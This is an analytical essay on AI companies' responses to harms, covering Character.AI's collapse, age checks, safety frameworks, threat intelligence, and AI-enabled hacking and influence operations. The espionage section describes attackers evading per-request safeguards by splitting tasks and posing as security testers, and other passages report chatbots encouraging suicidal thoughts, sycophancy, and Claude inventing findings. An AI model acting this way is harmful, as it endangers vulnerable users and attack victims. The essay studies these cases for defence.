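Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company's accounts show that it was losing money regardless of the lawsuits.

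The figures come from a declaration that Adams filed in court. 404 Media reported them, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises them. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on its employees, or about $9.5 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Even if it had earned that much every month, it would have lost about $4.2 million a month before legal costs. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged this in its filings.

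The company had already cut its computing spending from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million a month in 2025. It had also stopped developing its own models, started adapting openly available ones, and introduced advertising. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

The lawsuits may still have hastened Character.AI's end. The company told the court that its dealings with regulators and possible liabilities from lawsuits had contributed to its cash shortage. Koebler points out that other AI companies also have enormous costs but keep raising money or can draw on advertising profits. Investors were presumably less willing to cover Character.AI's losses while it faced claims of unknown size, and the ban on minors can't have helped its revenue. Nobody has published figures that would separate these effects.

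Investors had valued Character.ai at $1 billion in 2023. In December 2026 a newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million, about 3% of that valuation. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A court still has to approve both deals, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

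Lawsuits give a company less reason to protect its users when it is close to failing. It can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so it has little of its own money at stake.

### What OpenAI added after it was sued

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. More families sued in November.

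At the end of September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents set, for example, quiet hours when their child can't use ChatGPT. In December it changed its rules for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17, heise online's *Youth protection* reported. In January 2026 it began rolling out age prediction, which uses account behavior to estimate whether a user is under 18. If the system estimates that a user is a minor, OpenAI reduces their exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. If the estimate is inconclusive, OpenAI treats the user as a minor, Android Authority reported.

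OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT about a month after the Raine family sued. It may have started work on them earlier, but teenagers had been using ChatGPT for well over two years, and letting parents set quiet hours doesn't require any advance in AI. Development time is therefore a poor excuse for the delay. It is a better excuse for the later release of age prediction, which took about four months longer and which OpenAI is still adjusting as it learns which signals are reliable.

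### Keeping children out

Anthropic instead barred minors from Claude. In February 2024, its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) required users to be at least 18, and *Age assurance on Claude*, a help page dated May 2026, repeats the rule. Both contradict The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a collection of users' complaints, which reported in September 2026 that the company had barred minors that week.

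Anthropic has changed how it enforces its minimum age. It had people confirm that they were adults when they opened an account, which doesn't stop children who lie. In December 2025 it described a classifier that flags users who mention being under 18, and said it was developing another to detect subtler signs. It now disables accounts that appear to belong to minors, and owners can regain access by proving they are adults. New laws in some American states also require app stores to verify users' ages and share them with developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the company uses this information to block minors and is introducing the check state by state. What users noticed in September may have been one of those stages.

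Every age-detection system inconveniences some adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in ChatGPT's teenage mode who resented having to hand over more personal details to get out. Minors are far more common than people trying to build weapons, so a much larger share of an age-detection system's flags will be correct than of a biology filter's. But if a system wrongly flagged 1% of 500 million adults, five million people would have to prove their age or accept a restricted product. OpenAI treats users as minors when their age is in doubt, which protects more children but also wrongly flags more adults.

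How much privacy users give up depends on how the company checks their age. OpenAI uses an outside firm, Persona, which may ask for a selfie or an identity document. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. According to Anthropic's help page, Anthropic uses Yoti, which can estimate age from a selfie without any document. Yoti deletes the image as soon as it has checked the person's age and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed. Anthropic's arrangement is better because the company holds no birth date that someone could steal by breaking into its systems.

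Some users don't want their age checked at all. The AI Downside quotes one who would rather cancel than show identification, and would switch to an openly available model. The company loses a subscription when an adult does this, but a teenager who does it may end up using a model with no age limit or helpline.

Companies also hold users' conversations, which can be far more revealing than a passport. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale of Character.AI's assets because of what children had told its chatbots. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. It can keep that promise only for the minors it has identified. Better age checks would have protected the privacy of the minors it missed, even though most objections to age checks are about privacy.

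### What the safety frameworks looked for

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, covered hacking, weapons, autonomy and persuasion. Persuasion came closest to the harm in these lawsuits, but it concerned a model's power to change what people believe or do. Neither the framework nor the policies of OpenAI's main rivals had a category for emotional dependence, in which a user relies on a chatbot as they would on a friend or partner. Anthropic's policy concentrated on weapons and on models that could do AI research. Google DeepMind's policy began in 2024 with autonomy, biology, hacking and AI research. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation, by which it meant large-scale misuse.

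In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence campaigns. Of these measures, only the Model Spec has much relevance to a lonely teenager using a chatbot.

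OpenAI also published five criteria for the dangers it would track. A danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A few deaths would fall far below that threshold. But if a chatbot with 500 million users contributed to the death of one user in 100,000 each year, the resulting 5,000 deaths a year would be enough to count as severe, although they would happen one at a time in different places.

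Even then, the danger would probably fail the last two criteria. "Net new" harm is harm that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and people were already growing attached to companion chatbots by then. "Instantaneous or irremediable" harm is felt at once or can't be prevented once it has begun. Each death is irreversible, but a pattern of deaths builds up over months, so a company has time to notice it and change its product. These criteria are a reasonable way to select dangers that a company must prepare for in advance, but they exclude, almost by design, harm that accumulates through many small incidents, which Karnofsky had admitted such policies handle badly.

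In a footnote, OpenAI explained that its other safety work covered less severe harms, and that it had set a high bar for the framework so that the worst dangers would get enough attention. Leaving out emotional dependence therefore didn't mean that OpenAI was ignoring it. But the company committed to test each major model for the dangers on the framework's list, and to hold back any model too dangerous to release without better safeguards. It made no such promise about persuasion after taking it off the list.

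Outsiders disagreed about the change at the time. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an AI safety researcher from another organisation said it seemed reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that persuasion "may be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children". The Raine family sued OpenAI four months later.

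### Hard to foresee, or ranked too low?

Companies might have responded late because nobody could have foreseen this harm, or because they could foresee it but had other priorities. The dates of the warnings help decide between these explanations.

| Date | Warning |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | Anthropic starts testing Claude for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear |
| February 2023 | Italy's data protection authority acts against Replika, a companion chatbot, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people |
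| August 2024 | OpenAI, in its system card for GPT-4o, discusses the risk that users will come to rely on the model emotionally |
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues Character.AI |
| April 2025 | Radsch warns that persuasion may endanger children |
| August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI |

OpenAI can't plausibly claim surprise. It had described emotional reliance in its own document a year before the Raine family sued, and by then Setzer's death had been national news for ten months. Character.AI had less warning before Setzer died, but Italy's regulator had acted against a similar product a year earlier because of the same danger to children. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the attorneys general allege Character.AI knew its chatbots "posed serious safety risks", an allegation the settlements left untested.

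Character.AI could also have used simple arithmetic to work out that some of its teenage users were almost certainly suicidal, though not which ones. The American suicide rate for ages 14 to 18 is more than five per 100,000 a year. At a rate of five, about 105 of the company's young users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbots had no effect, assuming that each of its 2.1 million minors' accounts belonged to a different active user.

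It was much harder to know whether a chatbot would make things worse for them. In the same system card, OpenAI suggested that companionship from AI might benefit lonely people. Common ways of testing could also make a model look safer than it was. In December 2025 Anthropic published results on how its models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved a clear risk, but in only 56% of longer conversations. The newer Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of the longer conversations. A company that tested only single messages would have found few problems, but the teenagers in these cases had talked to their chatbots for months.

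But a company could act before settling that question, because the first protections were cheap. Suppose a helpline notice and parental controls cost $10 million a year. American regulators value preventing one death at more than that, so the protections would be worthwhile if they saved one life a year, or about one in a hundred of the deaths in the example above. They might save that many even if chatbots never made anyone worse, because they would reach people in crisis who may not be talking to anyone else.

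The harm was visible, but companies ranked it too low, apparently for different reasons. Catastrophe-focused frameworks partly explain this at OpenAI, which removed persuasion from its framework's list of risks six months after the Setzer lawsuit. They can't explain it at Character.AI, which wasn't among the twelve companies whose policies METR compared. That company sold attachment, so anything that weakened attachment would also have made its product less appealing.

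Companies that sell general assistants face a milder form of the same conflict. Anthropic tested whether its models could recover after an earlier model had flattered a user or gone along with a false belief. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more. Anthropic had reduced pushback in Opus because it can feel excessive to users. It had been testing for sycophancy for three years by then, but still had to decide how much warmth to give up.

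## Using information about threats to set priorities

OpenAI had early warning that users might come to rely on ChatGPT emotionally, but it ranked the danger too low. With other threats, a company may get no warning until the harm has begun. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore employ investigators to find out who is misusing their models and how. Their findings, called threat intelligence, help only if the company changes what it builds in response and has enough time to build it.

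### Where the information comes from

Before anyone has attempted a particular harm, a company relies mostly on threat modelling, in which specialists work out how someone could cause that harm. Their conclusions are educated guesses because they have no actual attackers to study.

AI companies also learn about people who have tried to misuse their models by investigating accounts. Software flags suspicious accounts, then investigators read what the users did, look for connected accounts and ban the misused ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

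Incident reports cover accidents too, such as the break-ins during tests, where there was no attacker to investigate.

Other organizations have information about threats that an AI company lacks. An AI company sees only what an attacker asked its model to do, while a firm that runs email systems sees what happens to the victims. Intelligence agencies may know what a hostile government is looking for. They usually brief companies in confidence, so a company may change its plans without being able to tell customers why.

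### From an attacker to a safeguard

A threat model starts with an attacker and follows each step to the harm. For example, OpenAI has shut down many romance scam operations, in which criminals pretend to fall in love with people to get money from them. A simple threat model of these scams might look like this.

| Step | What the scammers need | Where a safeguard could act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Get a chatbot | Accounts | The AI company checks new accounts and bans known offenders |
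| 2. Invent people to play | Convincing profiles and pictures | The AI company's filters refuse the request |
| 3. Find victims | The attention of lonely people | A social network reviews its advertisements |
| 4. Win their trust | Weeks of messages to many people at once | The AI company looks for accounts running the same romance many times over |
| 5. Collect the money | A payment | A bank questions unusual transfers |

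The company can then estimate how much harm each safeguard would prevent. Suppose the scammers' advertisements reach 10,000 people, 1% of them reply, and 10% of those who reply pay, leaving ten victims. If the AI company's filter makes the profiles less convincing, so that only 0.8% reply, there are eight victims. If the social network instead blocks 90% of the advertisements, there is one victim.

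These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a real scam in which targeted social media advertisements did seem to be a key reason people responded. An AI company that discovers such a scam may therefore do more good by reporting the advertisements than by improving its own filter.

The steps also help a company see what AI changes. Criminals wrote false love letters long before chatbots, but they couldn't cheaply keep up hundreds of conversations at once, so a chatbot would probably help them most with step 4.

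A detailed threat model can still be wrong about the attacker. Anthropic designed its biology filters for someone who needs help over a long period. An expert stuck on one question would need much less help, and filters aimed at universal jailbreaks might not stop that person. A company can reduce this risk by writing down what it would expect investigators to see if its threat model were right, then checking whether they see it.

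### What a warning is worth

Information about threats costs money, so a company needs some idea of what it would gain from having more. Suppose again, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $20 million and works perfectly, that the company would lose $400 million if it needed the safeguard and didn't have it, and that the chance of needing it is 5%. Building the safeguard costs $20 million, and not building it also costs $20 million on average (5% of $400 million). The company is therefore at the break-even point and has no reason to prefer either option.

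Now suppose the company can wait for a warning and build the safeguard only if it gets one. It has an 80% chance of getting a warning if it will need the safeguard, and a 10% chance of getting a false one if it won't.

| What happens | Chance | Cost if it happens | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs the safeguard and gets a warning | 5% × 80% = 4% | $20 million | $0.8 million |
| Needs the safeguard but gets no warning | 5% × 20% = 1% | $400 million | $4 million |
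| Doesn't need it but gets a false warning | 95% × 10% = 9.5% | $20 million | $1.9 million |
| Doesn't need it and gets no warning | 95% × 90% = 85.5% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | 100% | | $6.7 million |

The average cost falls from $20 million to $6.7 million, so the company should be willing to pay up to $13.3 million for the warning.

Most of the warnings are false. The company gets a warning 13.5% of the time, and when it does, the chance of needing the safeguard is 4 / 13.5, or about 30%. That is still well above the 5% break-even point, so the company should build the safeguard. Without a warning, the chance falls to 1 / 86.5, or about 1.2%, and the company should not build it.

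The warning is valuable because it can change the decision. If p were 50%, the absence of a warning would lower it only to 18%, and the company should build the safeguard either way. The warning would then be worth nothing. So threat intelligence is most useful for threats a company is undecided about, which may not be the ones it fears most.

Timing matters even more. Suppose half the correct warnings arrive too late. In those cases, which make up 2% of the total, the company pays for the safeguard and still suffers the loss. This adds 2% × $400 million, or $8 million, to the average cost, raising it to $14.7 million. The warning is then worth $5.3 million.

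If the company improved its detection enough to catch every real need, but half the warnings still came late, the value of the warnings would rise only to $7.1 million. Getting the original warnings in time would bring their value back to $13.3 million. A company in this position should work on speed before accuracy. It can also shorten the lead time by doing slow work, such as hiring, in advance and leaving the rest until a warning comes.

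### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blames a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

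The attackers had found a weakness in safeguards that check one request at a time. They split the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and they told Claude they worked for security firms testing defences. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. A stricter filter on individual requests might still have missed them, but a system that looked for patterns across many requests could have caught them sooner.

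Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went. Afterwards it improved its classifiers that flag hacking and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It had expected hackers to hand more of their work to AI, but the speed of the change surprised it.

One campaign couldn't show whether other attackers were following the same trend. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 for how concerning its use of AI was. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

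Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of that rise. For every ten lower-risk accounts, Anthropic found about five riskier ones in the first half and nearly 13 in the second. For better detection to explain the whole change, Anthropic's ability to find riskier accounts must have improved about two and a half times as much as its ability to find the others. That seems like a lot for six months. However, the study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which could also have skewed the result.

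The usual signs of a dangerous hacker did not predict risk well. The spying campaign scored 100 but used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The best indicator of a high score was using AI to move between machines inside a network the attacker had already entered, which only 54 of the 832 accounts did. Anthropic devised the score and gave such actions heavy weight, which may partly explain the link. The company has since expanded its detection to cover behavior associated with high scores.

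By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the campaign's methods among every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. The 2025 case had been a good early warning of what other hackers would do. Yet Anthropic had dropped hacking from its main policy on catastrophic risk only three months after publishing its account of the campaign.

Anthropic responded in its Frontier Safety Roadmap by setting a goal of fully automating attack investigations by 1 January 2027. The system would look for patterns across many users and conversations with little or no human involvement, starting with possible hacking on some of the company's products. A team that spends ten days on each operation can investigate about 36 a year, so automation could greatly increase that number. It would also let Anthropic ban attackers and warn victims sooner. The deadline is more than 15 months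 after Anthropic detected the campaign, which gives a rough idea of the lead time for such a safeguard.

An automated investigator could accuse innocent customers. During the spying campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work. An investigator could make the same mistakes, and attackers are so rare that most flagged accounts may be innocent. Newer models may be more reliable, but a person should still review the evidence before Anthropic bans a business or reports somebody to the police.

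### Counting audiences instead of posts

A successful hack usually leaves evidence, such as a stolen database. Propaganda is harder to assess, because an operation can publish thousands of posts that hardly anyone reads. Reach, meaning how many real people saw a message and passed it on, is a better guide to harm than the number of posts.

OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its account of an influence operation it calls "Stop News". The operation's main X account, "Newstop Africa", had 172 followers, and none of its posts appeared to have been shared more than four times. Its YouTube channel claimed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had cited or re-shared the videos. A year earlier, OpenAI had placed the operation in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. OpenAI based that rating largely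 on the operation's apparent partnerships with other organisations.

After banning accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign, OpenAI again assessed impact separately in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The Russians had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives boasted of getting false stories into the news and, in one case, of provoking a response from a member of the European Parliament.

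Such reports are unusually revealing, but people writing to their boss have a reason to exaggerate, so OpenAI made its own assessment of the campaigns' impact. It found that campaigns aimed at established news outlets seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

The more effective methods in these influence operations needed little from AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These recruits seem to have produced much of the centre's published material themselves. The Iranians invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets. The AI-written comments they posted on social media drew little attention.

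A filter that stopped ChatGPT from writing political comments would have blocked the least effective part of the Iranian campaign. It would also have kept many ordinary people from getting help expressing an opinion. Banning the operators and warning editors about the invented journalists seems more useful. In February 2026, OpenAI had similarly found that the popularity of the accounts posting a message probably mattered more than whether AI had written it.

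These findings give some support to OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to handle influence campaigns through investigations instead of a capability threshold. But they cover only the campaigns OpenAI caught, and reach is an imperfect measure because a forged document meant to mislead one minister can succeed with a single reader.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

A company sometimes first learns of a threat by testing its own model. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had already told the US government.

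Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that are supposed to be impossible to solve in a reasonable time. Engineers have long expected quantum computers to solve some of them one day, so the US standards agency, NIST, has published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. The newly found weaknesses don't affect those standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch to the new standards in several years, but will now do so in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

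A smaller sign had come in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, but both showed that a model could make progress on problems cryptographers had studied closely, which was a reason to keep testing.

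Governments and companies responded differently to the December finding.

| Who | Deadline for switching | Effect of the finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Moved up from several years out |
| US federal agencies | 2030 | None announced; an earlier order had already moved it from 2035 |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | None |

Otto (2026) reports the federal deadline in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, and Martin (2026) reports the British one in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to quantum-resistant encryption. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, called the discovery new and valid, but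 he didn't expect criminals to be able to use it.

These responses can all be reasonable because organizations differ in how hard it is to switch safely and how much they could lose if they don't. A hospital that switches in a hurry may break equipment that patients depend on. An AI company can update its systems more easily, and it holds model weights and secrets that governments would like to steal, so it should act before the hospital if p is the same for both.

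The warning was useful partly because a remedy already existed. NIST took about eight years to choose its first post-quantum standards, which it published in 2024. If it had waited for proof that quantum computers would be built, organisations would now have no standards to switch to. A safeguard designed for one threat turned out to help against another, as Karnofsky hoped would happen with what he calls robustly beneficial work.

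The replacement has uncertainties of its own. In November Anthropic shared a separate result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. Otto linked this research to the NSA's advice, but the companies say it is unrelated to the weaknesses they reported. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks on those standards. The group still expects somebody to improve the attack. It recommends continuing the switch to the new standards, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one scheme after the next discovery.

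Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This will probably hinder some legitimate research, since cryptographers learn whether a scheme is safe by trying to break it. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing such research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The safeguards would therefore only delay attacks at best, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the other laboratories are.

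The companies haven't named the affected algorithms or published their methods. This protects systems that still use the algorithms, but most organisations can't estimate p themselves and have to decide whose advice to rely on. On 2 December, eight large technology companies backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but gave no details of the threat. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common methods, could be at risk. A day later, Whitehouse said that members of the public generally "should not worry about their bank account security".

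### Sharing between companies

The companies passed the cryptography finding to the US government, which passed it to Britain through classified channels. AI companies can also share less sensitive information with each other directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that had sponsored the biology trial, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as unauthorised access, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

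Sharing information about threats is valuable because attackers don't stay with one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of the same operation. Suppose an operation uses three companies' models, and each company has an independent 30% chance of noticing its part. If any company that notices tells the other two, all three can act whenever at least one notices. This raises each company's chance of being able to act from 30% to 66% (1 − 0.7³), without any improvement in detection.

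These figures are invented, and they apply only if companies share promptly and the other companies can recognise the attacker from what they receive. Members publish little about what they exchange, so outsiders can't tell how often a report from one company has changed another's safeguards.

Companies can also learn by testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in summer 2025 to look for problems their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Companies can also publish what they find. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of hacking techniques, has added the 2025 spying campaign, so security teams can compare it with attacks on their own networks. Guru and colleagues found that the catalogue still has no category for an AI system that runs a whole attack by itself, and Anthropic is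 discussing this gap with MITRE.

### What companies can't see

Anthropic has records of how people use Claude, but not of how they use ChatGPT or a model running on their own computers. If it makes Claude harder to misuse, some attackers will switch to other models, and Anthropic will record less misuse even if the attacks continue elsewhere. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in its September 2026 cases, apart from one case involving distillation. The safeguards on those models may have worked, but attackers may also have preferred models with weaker filters, or Anthropic may have missed some attackers.

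Past attackers can also be a poor guide to future ones. In the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, people mostly used AI to prepare attacks, and comparatively few used it inside a victim's network. A company that built its safeguards around the typical case would have focused on malware and paid too little attention to the most dangerous behavior.

For rare catastrophes there may be no cases to study. If three years pass without one, and the chance is the same each year, the record can't rule out a yearly chance as high as 63% (at the usual 95% level), because three quiet years in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Nobody thinks the chance is that high, but the record alone can't distinguish it from one in a million. Estimates of the chance therefore have to come almost entirely from threat models and expert judgment. A company that ranked threats by the number of past cases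 would put fraud far above biological weapons every year, right up to a biological attack.

Publishing detailed threat intelligence about how attackers got past a filter can teach others to do the same, so Anthropic leaves parts of its Roadmap out of the public version. But omissions make a report harder to check, and the company that publishes it often benefits, because an account of a foiled attack makes the company look vigilant and its model look powerful. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable statements without question. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Two of the signatories, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, sell security products.

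A warning from a company with a commercial interest can still be true, and outsiders can sometimes check it. Anthropic's September cases included Russian spies who attacked guests through hotel wifi, and Microsoft had published its own account of that method in July. Accounts from two companies that see different parts of the same operation are much better evidence than one company's description of its own success.

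### What expert opinion can add

When companies have few cases to learn from, they can ask specialists which safeguards they would choose. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures taken from earlier research. The experts' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons and discrimination.

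The three measures that did best in the survey were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each would be effective in all four areas of risk the survey covered, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination of measures.

All three are mainly ways of getting information. This makes sense when a company doesn't know which threat will appear, because an audit or an incident report can help with many threats, while a filter for one subject helps with only one. In the example above, the company likewise did better by paying for a good warning than by committing immediately. But information alone doesn't stop attackers, and a company that only audited its models would still need time to build protections against whatever it found.

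The survey is also less useful for setting a budget than for making a shortlist. Even if experts agree that a measure would work, a company still doesn't know how much harm it would prevent per dollar, or which measure to drop when it is short of engineers. The experts answered before AI agents had broken into real companies and before models had found flaws in working cryptography, so some might now choose differently. Experts can also be wrong about details they know well, as the virologists were about the laboratory trial.

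Companies could get more from experts by asking narrower questions than "Is this safeguard effective?", which invites a general opinion. For example, a company could ask what an expert would expect to see six months before the safeguard was needed. The answer would give investigators something to look for, and the company could later check whether the expert was right.
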